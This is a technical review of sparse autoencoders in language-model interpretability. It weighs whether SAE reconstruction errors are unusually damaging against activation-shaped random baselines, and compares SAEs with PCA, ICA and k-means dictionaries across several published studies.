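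The matrix $F$ describes the plateau close to $x$, but not where its edge is. Suppose two perturbations of equal length have the same value of $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$, but only the first is long enough to cross the edge in its direction. The first changes the prediction completely and the second hardly changes it. An average over millions of tokens includes both cases, and the tokens on which a perturbation has crossed an edge can contribute most of that average.

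Some of the flatness comes from using KL divergence as the measure. Under the second-order formula, KL divergence starts out as a parabola, which looks flat near zero. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw step-like KL curves even when they perturbed the last layer's output, after which the model only converts the activation into probabilities. They therefore preferred to measure how far the perturbation moves the activation after the last layer. On that measure, the curve starts as a sloping line and still rises steeply afterwards, so the plateaus are not only an artefact of KL divergence.

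### The five directions

Lee and Heimersheim changed the activation from $x$ to $x + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the length of the perturbation. In most of their experiments they did this at every token, in the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 101. For scale, two unrelated activations at that layer are 81.59 apart on average.

They compared five kinds of random direction. In the table, $x^{\text{cov}}$ is an artificial activation drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and $x^{\text{real}}$ is the model's actual activation on an unrelated token.

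| Name | Direction, before scaling to length 1 | Follows the spread of activations | Subtracts $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | $u$ | no | no |
| Cov-random difference | $x^{\text{cov}} - x$ | yes | yes |
| Real difference | $x^{\text{real}} - x$ | yes | yes |
| Cov-random mixture | $x_1^{\text{cov}} - x_2^{\text{cov}}$ | yes | no |
| Real mixture | $x_1^{\text{real}} - x_2^{\text{real}}$ | yes | no |

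The two "difference" directions come from Heimersheim and Mendel, who knew that isotropic noise was much too mild a control and wanted a better one. They used the direction towards another real activation as an easily obtained substitute for a feature direction, and the direction towards an artificial activation as the random baseline. The output changed sooner along the direction towards the real activation, and they took this as a sign that models are especially sensitive to features.

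However, both directions remove the original activation as they add the new one. If $x$ and the target have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$, then a share $(1-c)/2$ of the direction's squared length lies along $-x$, which removes the original activation. Giglemiani and colleagues measured an average $c$ of about 0.42 between real activations at layer 1, after subtracting the SAE's decoder bias. At that value, the share is 29%, compared with almost zero for a direction unrelated to $x$.

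Erasing part of the original activation makes a perturbation more damaging than its length suggests. For example, if an activation of length 1 moves 0.707 towards a perpendicular activation of the same length, it ends up halfway between the two and turns by 45 degrees. If it moves the same distance perpendicular to its original direction, it turns by only about 35 degrees. Because GPT-2's layers rescale the residual stream, a larger angle means a larger change in their input.

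Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that the subtraction matters. At layer 6, the cov-random and real differences each raised the KL divergence more than the corresponding mixtures did. They concluded that a baseline containing $-x$ is unfair to SAE latents and SAE errors, which need not contain it. In the forum version of the paper (September 2024), Lee reports the same ordering at layer 2, though the gap there is much smaller when measured by the change in the last layer's activations instead of the KL divergence.

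The mixtures avoid the problem by taking the difference between two activations that have no connection with $x$. The reason for using two becomes clear if one writes an activation as a constant vector plus a sum of features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\,d_i,$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Subtracting one activation from another removes the constant $b$ and leaves only feature directions. About half of them have negative amounts, which may mean nothing to the model. A mixture also has an average of zero and a covariance of $2\Sigma$, so after rescaling it is exactly the activation-shaped perturbation of the formula above.

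With the new baselines, Heimersheim and Mendel's main finding about directions almost vanished. The real mixture affected the output only slightly more than the cov-random mixture. Heimersheim added a note to the original post saying that he had become less confident in the result, because baseline effects might explain most of it. Baseline effects do not quite explain all of it, since both of the earlier directions subtracted $x$ but differed from each other.

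The second-order formula also predicts the near-tie between the two mixtures, because it depends only on the perturbation's covariance and length, and real and artificial activations have the same covariance. Real activations have structure that a normal distribution lacks, such as clusters and sparse features, but this can affect the average only where the approximation fails.

### The comparison with SAE errors

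Lee and Heimersheim then placed the mixture perturbations at distance $\varepsilon$ from the original activation, as Gurnee had done with isotropic ones. The mixtures' average KL divergence was generally much closer to the SAE reconstruction's than that of the isotropic perturbations. At layer 6 it was nearly the same as the reconstruction's, both for Bloom's SAE and for other SAEs with different L0 values. In their abstract, they describe the errors as "no longer pathologically high" against the improved baseline.

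The body of the paper is more cautious. It reports considerable variation between layers but doesn't explain it. According to the caption in Lee's forum version, the SAE reconstruction's KL divergence is higher than the cov-random mixture's in some layers and lower in others. The forum version's summary also warns about this variation after stating the headline claim, but the paper's abstract omits the warning. Lee did not know whether the variation came from the baseline, the SAEs or peculiarities of certain layers. The two KL divergences were closest in the layer they examined in most detail, which they had chosen because another group's SAEs were available there.

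The evidence supports a weaker claim than the abstract's. Most of the gap Gurnee found in GPT-2 small disappears once the random directions follow the spread of activations. In the gap that remains, SAE error is more harmful than the baseline at some layers and less harmful at others. The abstract is right that these averages can be explained without a pathology specific to SAEs. But the differences at individual layers mean that SAE error is not equivalent to the baseline, and an average over all twelve layers would hide them.

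The comparison also relies on average KL divergence, as its authors acknowledge. In individual curves, the mixtures usually changed the output more than isotropic noise did, but the pattern was less clear than in the averages. They did not repeat Gurnee's test of many random draws for the same token, which showed that some reconstructions are typical of random points and others are far worse.

### Damage as a sign of success

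The commenter who defended SAEs on Gurnee's post gave a different explanation for the gap, which is that the model filters out isotropic noise but not errors along the directions it uses. This argument relies on a theory of how a network could compute with more features than it has dimensions. In that theory, every active feature slightly disturbs the readings of many others, and these disturbances accumulate from layer to layer unless the network corrects them. It could do so by, for example, treating any reading below a threshold as zero.

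In GPT-2 small, such a threshold would separate the two kinds of error. An isotropic perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ changes a reading along any given direction by about $0.036\,\varepsilon$. If the model ignored changes below $0.15\,\varepsilon$, on average fewer than one reading in 24,576 would exceed the threshold. Suppose an SAE has the right directions but gets 30 latent values wrong by equal amounts, producing an error of the same length. If the 30 directions are roughly orthogonal, each reading changes by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18\,\varepsilon$, and all 30 exceed the threshold. So the better the SAE's directions match the model's, the worse its errors look compared with isotropic noise of the same length.

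Gurnee objected that, if this theory were right, SAE reconstructions should always fall in the tail of the random draws, and the draws should differ little from one another in their effect. The first prediction is stricter than the theory requires. An SAE error too small to push any reading over its threshold would be filtered out like noise, so on some tokens the SAE error and the random perturbation could do equally little harm.

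A tie with activation-shaped noise doesn't refute the commenter either. Under the same theory, the difference between two real activations consists of perhaps a couple of hundred feature directions, so it should get past the filter more easily than isotropic noise but less easily than an error concentrated in 30 latents. The theory and the simple variance account both predict that mixtures do more damage than isotropic noise. Distinguishing between them requires perturbing the SAE's own directions.

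### Perturbing single latents

Lindsey (2024), published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* a month after Gurnee's post, tested the effect of changing individual SAE latents. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. On tokens where a given latent was active, he either set its value to zero or doubled it, then passed the changed activation to the rest of the model and measured the increase in loss. He compared this with the effect of other perturbations of the same length, including isotropic noise, which he considered a weak baseline for the same reason as Gurnee.

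Lindsey concluded that SAE directions are generally high-leverage "levers" on the output, though he stressed that the results were preliminary. Giglemiani and colleagues report that he also found that removing a latent did significantly more damage than doubling it. These two changes are equal and opposite vectors, $\delta$ and $-\delta$, which have the same KL divergence under the second-order formula. The asymmetry therefore suggests that the perturbations are too large for the formula to describe.

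The asymmetry matters for SAE errors because they resemble removal more than doubling. A feature missing from the dictionary is missing from the reconstruction, and the L1 penalty shrinks the features that are present. In the earlier example, the activation has length 1, and the reconstruction has length 0.9 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. The error then has a cosine similarity of about 0.44 with $-x$, whereas a mixture perturbation averages zero. The new baseline may therefore be slightly too lenient in this respect, which would make a tie more favourable to the SAE than it looks. Gurnee's control with the angle and length of the reconstruction included the component along $-x$ but used isotropic directions for the rest. Nobody seems to have combined the two controls.

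Lee and Heimersheim also moved the layer-6 activation along the decoder vectors of single latents, chosen at random from those that fire somewhere in the data but not in the passage being tested. All of these directions changed the output more than isotropic noise did. Whether they had more or less effect than the cov-random mixture depended on the type of SAE and its L0.

This counts somewhat against the view that SAE latents are the directions the model uses. A single true feature should get past the filter more easily than a mixture of many, so its effect should be reliably larger. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 did have a larger effect, for every type of SAE tested. Sparser SAEs may find more important features, but Lee points out that their latents might just lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most, in which case variance alone would explain the larger effect.

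### Pure directions and their mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since found a more precise way to separate the two explanations. If the damage depends on the perturbation through a quadratic form such as $\delta^{\top}F\,\delta$, the model can have at most $d$ independent sensitivities, one for each dimension, so it cannot be specially sensitive to tens of thousands of feature directions at once. A filter with thresholds can be sensitive to that many, and if the model has one, it should react more weakly to a mixture of two features than to either feature alone, after adjusting for its sensitivity to each.

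To look for this trace, they rotated an activation towards mixtures of two directions in varying proportions. For each mixture they recorded the angle $\alpha$ at which the change in the second-to-last layer reached a set threshold. Let $\varphi$ be the mixing angle (0 for the first direction alone, 90 degrees for the second alone), and let $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ be the angles needed along each direction on its own. They fitted the curve

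$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

An exponent of $p = 2$ gives an ellipse, as a quadratic form does. With a larger exponent, a perturbation that mixes directions must go further than one along a single direction before the model responds.

The exponent averaged 2.28 (95% confidence interval 2.14 to 2.47) for the decoder vectors of 33 highly active SAE latents at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B. It was 2.03 for PCA directions, which are the directions of greatest variance, and 2.03 for isotropic directions. It was 2.05 for averages of 30 differences between randomly paired activations, a control similar to Lee and Heimersheim's real mixture. So the spread of activations can make the model sensitive to a direction without making it more sensitive to that direction than to mixtures containing it, and SAE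 latents have a property that activation-shaped noise lacks.

The effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a $\sin\alpha$ $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a pure direction does. At $p = 2.28$, that is about 4% larger, compared with 41% if each direction had a fully independent threshold. SAE latents that only roughly match the true features would lower the exponent $p$. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them.

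Directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender or language, had an exponent of 2.42 in Gemma 2 9B, and the result held in five other models. The SAE result comes from a single SAE at one layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also warn that a high exponent is apparently not enough to identify a feature, because their preliminary searches for directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features. A high exponent also does not prove that the model corrects errors in the way the theory describes. The model could have learned to be robust for other reasons, or it could move any activation outside the usual region back towards that region.

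A similar exchange took place in the comments on Heimersheim and Mendel's post. One commenter argued that plateaus and sensitive directions would appear in any model that behaves correctly and represents features as directions, whether or not it has more features than dimensions (superposition). Heimersheim conceded that superposition need not be the explanation, but still thought the results required some form of error correction.

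### SAEs trained on the output

End-to-end SAEs, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, offer a partial test of whether harmful errors are a sign that an SAE has found the right directions. If they are, one would expect an SAE trained to preserve the model's output to show them clearly. During training, end-to-end SAEs minimize the KL divergence between the original prediction and the prediction after splicing, instead of the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. A second version also keeps the activations in later layers close to their original values.

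Lee's plot of KL divergence against distance from the original activation shows that end-to-end SAEs land further away than ordinary ones but have a much lower KL divergence. Lee and Heimersheim also scaled the errors from each type of SAE to a range of lengths at layer 6. For ordinary SAEs, the KL divergence followed roughly the same curve as for the cov-random mixture. For both end-to-end versions, it stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply.

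These SAEs do very well on an equal-distance test because their errors do less damage than activation-shaped noise of the same length. This follows almost directly from their training, which penalizes errors only where the output is sensitive and lets them grow everywhere else. An SAE scored by the ratio of its KL divergence to that of an equal-length random baseline could therefore improve its score by making its harmless errors larger.

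Lee and Heimersheim compared the latents of three SAEs with similar L0, between 27.5 and 31.4. Perturbations along the latents of the plain end-to-end SAE changed the model's output least. The ordinary SAE's latents changed it more than those of the second end-to-end version at short perturbation lengths, and the difference shrank at longer ones. Lee and Heimersheim had expected end-to-end latents to have the larger effect, since training on the output should find the directions that matter for it. They suspect that end-to-end latents are more isotropic, and Lee adds that the plain version may lower its KL divergence by using parts of the space that real activations rarely occupy. Comparing the SAEs at similar L0 may also be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more of the model's performance with the same number of active latents.

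The plain end-to-end SAE demonstrates that an SAE can have a low Gurnee ratio without having good directions. If the commenter's argument is right, a high ratio isn't proof of bad directions either.

### Activations built from SAE latents

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether activations are sums of a few independent SAE latents. If they are, a new sum of suitable latents should affect the model as a real activation does. They built such sums in three ways, using GPT-2 small and Bloom's SAE at layer 1. The simplest method replaced the active latents of a real activation with random ones. The second chose replacements that fire about as often as the originals. The third also reproduced the cosine similarities between the strongest latent and each of the others.

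In their first experiment, they moved real activations towards each kind of target in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the last layer's activation changed fastest. An earlier step means the model is more sensitive to that direction.

| Target | Average step of fastest change | Perturbation length at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 | 20.6 |
| Most careful synthetic activation | 43.5 | 21.7 |
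| Synthetic activation matched for frequency only | 49.6 | 24.8 |
| Random activation with the right mean and covariance | 52.5 | 26.2 |

The careful recipe came close to real activations, but some of its advantage over the simpler recipe came from having targets nearer to the starting point. When the researchers measured progress as a share of the way to the target, the averages for the two recipes were 55.7 and 57.1, against 51.7 for real targets and 64.9 for random ones. All of these directions also subtract the original activation, which is the flaw Lee and Heimersheim identified.

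The second experiment moved from synthetic activations towards random ones to test whether synthetic activations also have plateaus. Real activations had the widest plateaus. The carefully constructed synthetic activations had plateaus no wider than those of random vectors with the same covariance as real activations, and synthetic activations matched only for frequency had narrower ones. In a separate test, the SAE's reconstruction error accounted for very little of the difference.

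This result limits the commenter's argument. If the model corrected errors separately for each SAE latent, any sparse sum of latents with plausible values should be stable, but these sums were not stable. Either the SAE's directions are not quite the ones the model uses, or stability depends on which features occur together. Giglemiani and colleagues favour the explanation that there is further structure among the latents. They did not control for which latents tend to fire on the same token, and they tested only one layer of one small model, at the last position of short passages.

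### Interpreting a tie

When an SAE's error and activation-shaped noise of the same length have the same average KL divergence, the SAE's error is no more harmful, on average, than a typical difference between activations of that length. This is enough to stop calling the error at layer 6 of GPT-2 small "pathological", but both the error and the noise could still do serious damage. An error of length 20 at that layer would be about a quarter of the average distance between two unrelated activations. If it matched the noise in KL divergence, it would disturb the prediction as much as adding that amount of unrelated content.

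Errors with the same average KL divergence can also be very different. Suppose that a random perturbation has a KL divergence of 0.1 on every token, while the SAE has 0.01 on nine tokens out of ten and 0.91 on the tenth. Both average 0.1, but a researcher who uses this SAE to study the tenth token will be badly misled. Engels and colleagues found that a linear map can predict much of the SAE error. This also suggests that the two kinds of error differ, because a linear map could not do the same for a mixture of two unrelated activations.

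Noise shaped like activations may also be the wrong match for SAE errors, whose covariance may be quite different. An SAE trained on squared error gains most by reconstructing the directions with the largest variance, so its errors should be spread more evenly across directions than the activations are. For instance, if the activations have variances of 99 and 1 in two directions, an SAE might leave an average squared error of 0.5 in each. Its errors would then have no preferred direction, and isotropic noise would be the fairer baseline.

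A better control would use random perturbations with the same covariance as the SAE's actual errors, which anyone with the SAE can compute. If these did as much damage as the real errors, the damage would come only from the directions in which the SAE tends to err. If the real errors did more damage, the SAE would be failing in ways that depend on the particular token, as Gurnee suspected. Lee and Heimersheim did not run this comparison.

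## PCA, clustering and other simple dictionaries

Lee and Heimersheim used the covariance of the activations to draw more realistic random errors. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, derives a dictionary from the same covariance and takes far less computation than training an SAE. If PCA could rebuild activations from as few numbers as an SAE does, or if its directions were as easy to interpret, there would be no benefit to training the SAE. SAEs usually do better in published comparisons, but the size and meaning of their advantage depend on what the experimenters held equal.

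### PCA as a dictionary

PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on, until it has as many directions as the activation has entries. Let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be these directions, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ the variances along them (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix) and $\mu$ the average activation. Keeping the first $k$ directions gives

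$$\hat{x} = \mu + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(v_i^{\top}(x-\mu)\big)\,v_i, \qquad \text{explained variance} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i}.$$

No linear map that passes the activation through $k$ numbers has a smaller mean squared error than PCA with $k$ components. An SAE can do better because it isn't linear. It selects $k$ of its $m$ latents separately for each token, while PCA uses the same $k$ directions for every token.

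Suppose activations have 100 entries, and each token's activation contains exactly one of 100 perpendicular features, with a strength of 1 or −1. If all features and signs are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so one principal component explains 1% of it. An SAE with 200 latents, one for each feature and sign, explains all of it with one active latent per token.

K-means clustering, at the opposite extreme from PCA, sorts the activations into $m$ clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. Only one latent is active per token, and it records only which cluster the activation belongs to. *SplInterp* (2025) treats SAEs as a bridge between k-means and PCA. Another common baseline, independent component analysis (ICA), looks for directions along which the distribution of activations is as far from normal as possible. A feature that is absent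 from most tokens and strong on a few produces such a direction.

An SAE can reproduce $k$-component PCA exactly using $2k$ latents, two for each principal component, with directions $v_i$ and $-v_i$. The ReLU zeroes at least one latent in each pair on any token, so at most $k$ are active. With $2d$ latents, a TopK SAE can also reproduce adaptive PCA, a stronger method that keeps the $k$ components with the largest coefficients on each token. Most SAEs have more than $2d$ latents, so if one has higher squared error than either kind of PCA at the same L0, its training missed a better solution that was available. Even a slightly lower error than PCA is a weak result.

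### What equal sparsity leaves out

An SAE with 32 active latents and a PCA with 32 components both describe a token with 32 numbers, but the SAE's description also includes which latents are active. With 24,576 latents, as in Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, the number of possible sets is so large that naming one takes

$$\log_2 \binom{24{,}576}{32} \approx 349 \text{ bits}.$$

This is an upper limit because some latents fire more often than others and some tend to fire together, so some sets are more likely than others. Fixed PCA uses the same components for every input, so the choice of components carries no information. In adaptive PCA, choosing 32 of 768 components carries up to 188 bits.

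Choosing components separately for each sample explains more variance even when the data has no features to find. In 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction, any 32 fixed components explain 4.2% of the variance, while keeping the 32 largest of the 768 coefficients on each sample explains about 25%. An SAE could therefore explain several times as much variance as fixed PCA on data with no structure.

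"Equal sparsity" is thus only one of several ways to match the two methods, and each tends to favour a different side.

| Held equal | How to do it | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Active coefficients | Compare an SAE with L0 of $k$ to $k$ components | Favours the SAE, whose choice of latents is free |
| Dictionary size | Train an SAE with only $d$ latents | Removes the SAE's larger dictionary; favours PCA if all components may be active |
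| Bits per token | Give PCA extra components to pay for the SAE's choice | Favours PCA more than matching coefficients does |
| Error length | Add components until PCA's error is as small as the SAE's | Removes any advantage in reconstruction; PCA needs many more coefficients |

To match bits, we have to decide how precisely to store each coefficient. At 8 bits per coefficient, the SAE in the example needs up to $349 + 32 \times 8 = 605$ bits, enough to store coefficients for about 76 principal components instead of 32. At 4 bits per coefficient, the SAE's total would be enough for 119. These bit counts leave out the dictionary itself, which has 32 times as many vectors as PCA's. The extra storage matters little when spread over billions of tokens, but a person who wants to read the dictionary has to go through all 24,576 entries.

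How to match a baseline to an SAE depends on the purpose. Bits are the right measure for compressing activations. For explaining a single prediction, the number of active latents is closer to the effort of reading the explanation, and the SAE's freedom to choose latents for each input is part of what makes it useful.

### Reconstruction with 64 coefficients

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) compared TopK SAEs with both kinds of PCA at 64 active coefficients in nine language models. They measured the error only outside the first principal component. In the middle layers of the models they studied, that component holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance, because a few tokens have enormous values in a few entries of the residual stream.

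Ordinary explained variance is almost useless for this comparison because so much of the variance lies in one direction. A one-component PCA already explains 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and would explain about 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33.0% of the variance outside the first component.

The table shows what share of that remaining variance each method leaves unexplained. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE adaptive PCA closes.

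| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Gap closed by adaptive PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.5% | 36.2% | 14.1% | 45% |
| Pythia-70M | 33.6% | 21.1% | 11.6% | 57% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.9% | 30.4% | 15.1% | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.0% | 52.8% | 22.9% | 31% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74.5% | 63.9% | 28.2% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 58.5% | 24.7% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.5% | 47.2% | 31.6% | 44% |
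| Gemma-2-2B | 52.3% | 42.6% | 20.7% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 43.5% | 21.0% | 28% |

In every model, SAEs explain more variance than adaptive PCA, which chooses components separately for each token. That choice accounts for between a quarter and a little over half of the SAE's advantage over fixed PCA. The rest comes from the SAE's own directions, partly because it has four times as many of them as the activation has entries. In GPT-2, recording which components were chosen takes up to 314 bits for adaptive PCA and up to 445 for the SAE. Adaptive PCA could use the difference to store about 16 more coefficients at 8 bits each, but that seems unlikely to reduce its unexplained variance from 36% to the SAE's 14%.

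The test data came from the set Delisle and Tan used to train the SAEs, which could understate the SAEs' error, but probably not by much. The Qwen SAE left 33.0% unexplained on held-out text, compared with 31.6% on the test data.

Choosing components separately for each input also accounts for a similar or larger share of the gap between fixed PCA and SAEs outside language models. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar comparison on two sets of vectors that neural networks computed from satellite data. With 16 coefficients, adaptive PCA closed 67% of the gap between fixed PCA and a BatchTopK SAE on one set and 50% on the other.

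### Interpretability

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the first large comparison of SAEs with PCA, based its main argument for SAEs on interpretability rather than reconstruction. It tested whether SAE latents in the residual stream of Pythia-70M are easier to describe than PCA directions, ICA directions, random directions and single entries of the activation. It scored 150 features for each method and layer. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 made the predictions, which were scored by correlation as in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' method.

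The SAE latents scored far higher on average than the baselines in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth. At layer 4 ICA scored about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE was barely better than the baselines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the scoring method may fail there, because people often understand late features best through their effect on the output, which the grader was not given. Single entries of the activation were no more interpretable than random directions.

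Cunningham and colleagues may have underestimated ICA. They fitted it on only about 4 million activations because it converges slowly, while PCA received as much data as the SAEs. ICA was also the closest classical competitor in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (2026), which compares the methods on recommender systems at matched average L0. Neither ICA nor PCA can have more directions than the activation has entries, so neither can represent a larger set of overlapping features.

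An SAE latent is inactive on most tokens, while a principal component has some value on nearly all of them, so SAE latents may seem more interpretable because rare events are easier to describe. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by keeping only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions active on each token, equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE for the same layer. Sparsity explained at most a small part of the SAE's lead. They also trained SAEs with fewer latents than the activation has dimensions, and these were about as interpretable as larger ones, so the lead doesn't depend on having more directions than PCA.

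The feature fired strongly on half of the scoring passages, which makes high values easy to spot. All scores fell when only random passages were used, but SAEs stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. Together, these controls make the result for early layers of Pythia-70M fairly convincing. They offer less support for SAEs in late layers, and the comparison used a very small model.

### Patching with latents and components

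Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether SAE latents isolate the information behind a particular behaviour. They used Pythia-410M and sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a second version with another name in place of Bob, then changed the activations of the first sentence towards those of the second, a few latents at a time:

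$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{z}_j - z_j)\,d_j.$$

Here $F$ is the set of latents to change, $z_j$ and $\bar{z}_j$ are the values of latent $j$ on the first and second sentences, and $d_j$ is its direction. A search procedure ranked the latents by usefulness over 50 examples. A lower KL divergence between the patched predictions and those for the second sentence meant a more successful patch.

At layer 11, the SAE reached a given KL divergence with fewer changes than PCA did. Part of this advantage follows from sparsity. If two sentences each activate 50 latents at a token, at most 100 latents can differ between them, whereas their activations usually differ along every principal component. But the SAE also required a smaller total change to the activation, which sparsity alone does not guarantee. A dictionary with the same architecture but no sparsity penalty didn't show the advantage,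 so it comes from the penalty rather than the architecture.

PCA is better at the other end of the curve because changing all its components replaces the activation completely, whereas changing all the SAE's latents leaves the first sentence's reconstruction error in place. SAEs with a stronger penalty had larger errors and a higher minimum KL divergence.

This experiment is closer to how researchers use SAEs than a reconstruction score is. It shows that, for this task, an SAE can concentrate a difference between two names into fewer directions than PCA can. Cunningham and colleagues expected the result to carry over to similar tasks, but they tested only this one.

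### The PCA baselines in SAEBench and AxBench

Two benchmarks from 2025 include something called PCA, and neither compares PCA and SAEs as reconstructions of equal sparsity.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues fitted PCA on 200 million activations and treated every component as a latent. PCA's reconstruction is therefore perfect, and its L0 is about the number of dimensions in the activation, which is 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs in the same charts have L0 values from 20 to 1,000, so comparing their loss recovered with PCA's shows only that PCA loses no information when it keeps every component.

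PCA is a more useful baseline in tests that examine components one at a time. Published Gemma SAEs scored significantly higher on auto-interpretability than principal components, MLP neurons or single entries of the residual stream. SAEBench's yes-or-no scoring suits latents that are clearly on or off, so Cunningham and colleagues' restricted version of PCA is the fairer comparison.

In sparse probing, another of the tests, the experimenters pick the $K$ latents that differ most between texts with and without some property, such as being in French, and train a simple classifier on those latents alone. SAEs and PCA therefore use the same number of coefficients. The SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially as $K$ rose from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at concepts that take several latents to express. The experimenters also had about 65,000 SAE latents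 to choose from, compared with 2,304 PCA components, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a few that fit by chance.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses the name PCA for a different method, which does not reconstruct activations. The benchmark tests how well various techniques detect a concept in text and how well they steer a model, which means changing its activations so that the output expresses the concept. For each concept, the PCA method takes only the first principal component of the activations from 72 example texts that express it. It uses this direction to detect the concept or adds it to the activations to steer the model.

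Wu and colleagues conclude that SAEs are not competitive on either task. They rank several methods above SAEs, including prompting, finetuning and the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. So the benchmark is evidence that labelled examples give better detectors than SAE latents do, but not that PCA gives a better dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of the steering result. They brought SAE steering close to the performance of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, by using supervision to select and label the latents.

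### Clustering

In *stefanhex's shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, Heimersheim describes a weekend experiment on whether SAEs explain so much variance simply because activations fall into clusters. He ran k-means on activations from layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with as many clusters as the SAEs had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000). The clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance with one active latent per token. Ordinary SAEs did about as well, and better ones often exceeded 90%. PCA followed by clustering also roughly matched ordinary SAEs.

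Naming one of 16,000 clusters takes only 14 bits, too few to describe evenly spread data well. By a standard result in information theory, 16,000 clusters can explain less than 4% of the variance of normally distributed noise spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the size of Pythia-70M's activations. The clusters can only have done so well because a few directions dominate the variance or because the activations form tight groups.

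Heimersheim's follow-up is weak evidence for the first explanation. He tentatively got 70% to 85% on random data, but he had not checked that code and told readers not to trust it. Delisle and Tan found that one direction holds most of the variance in mid-layer activations, which also fits this explanation. If it is right, both the clusters and the SAEs get most of their score from a few directions, and the score cannot distinguish a set of clusters from a sum of features.

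In the first version of the post, Heimersheim reported that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match the clusters. Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen found that his definition of explained variance differed from the one used for the SAE scores. After correcting this, he considered the result evidence neither for nor against SAEs. He also thought the SAEs in the comparison might be weak, and that the effect on the model's loss would matter more than reconstruction. In Engels's test on GPT-2, 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance. An SAE explained about 95%, leaving less than half as much unexplained, but it used 32 active latents to do so.

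### Splicing in PCA reconstructions

An obvious follow-up to Gurnee's experiment would be to splice in a PCA reconstruction whose error has the same length as the SAE's, then compare the KL divergences. Nobody seems to have published this. Delisle and Tan report that splicing in their SAEs raises the loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats, depending on the model, but they don't report the increase for PCA. SAEBench doesn't provide the comparison either, because its PCA reconstruction has zero error.

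To run the test, one would add principal components until PCA's mean squared error equalled the SAE's, then rescale the PCA error on each token to the length $\varepsilon$ of the SAE's error there. The second-order formula gives a rough prediction. PCA's error contains only the directions it dropped, so before the rescaling its average KL divergence would be about

$$\mathbb{E}\,D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i f_i,$$

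where $f_i$ is the model's sensitivity along component $i$, assumed to be the same for all tokens. If the model is less sensitive to directions in which activations vary little, PCA's error should be mild. In the earlier example where variance and sensitivity both fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{i}$ across 768 directions, dropping the second half of the components does about 0.6 times as much damage as an isotropic error of the same size, and a third as much as an activation-shaped one.

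If real models behaved like this, SAEs would probably do more damage than PCA at equal error. Their advantage would then be their short descriptions, not how well they preserve the information the model uses. If SAEs did less damage than PCA, that would be stronger evidence for them, because it would mean that they preserve low-variance directions that PCA discards but the model's predictions depend on.

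The test would also be relevant to the split between linear and nonlinear error. PCA's error before rescaling is a linear function of the activation, so it has no nonlinear part by Engels and colleagues' definition. If the SAE's error did more damage than PCA's at the same length, its nonlinear part would be one possible cause.

### What beating PCA establishes

PCA depends only on the average and covariance of the activations. The noise example shows that an SAE can beat fixed PCA at equal L0 without finding structure beyond variance. Beating adaptive PCA is better evidence of such structure, and the margins in Delisle and Tan's table are large. One could settle the question by training the same SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations and measuring how much worse its reconstruction gets.

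The interpretability results independently support this. ICA cannot pick out any particular directions in normally distributed data, because all directions look alike once every component has the same variance. In Cunningham and colleagues' test, plain-English descriptions fit the directions found by ICA and SAEs better than those found by PCA, at least in early layers. So the activations contain directions that stand out for reasons other than their variance.

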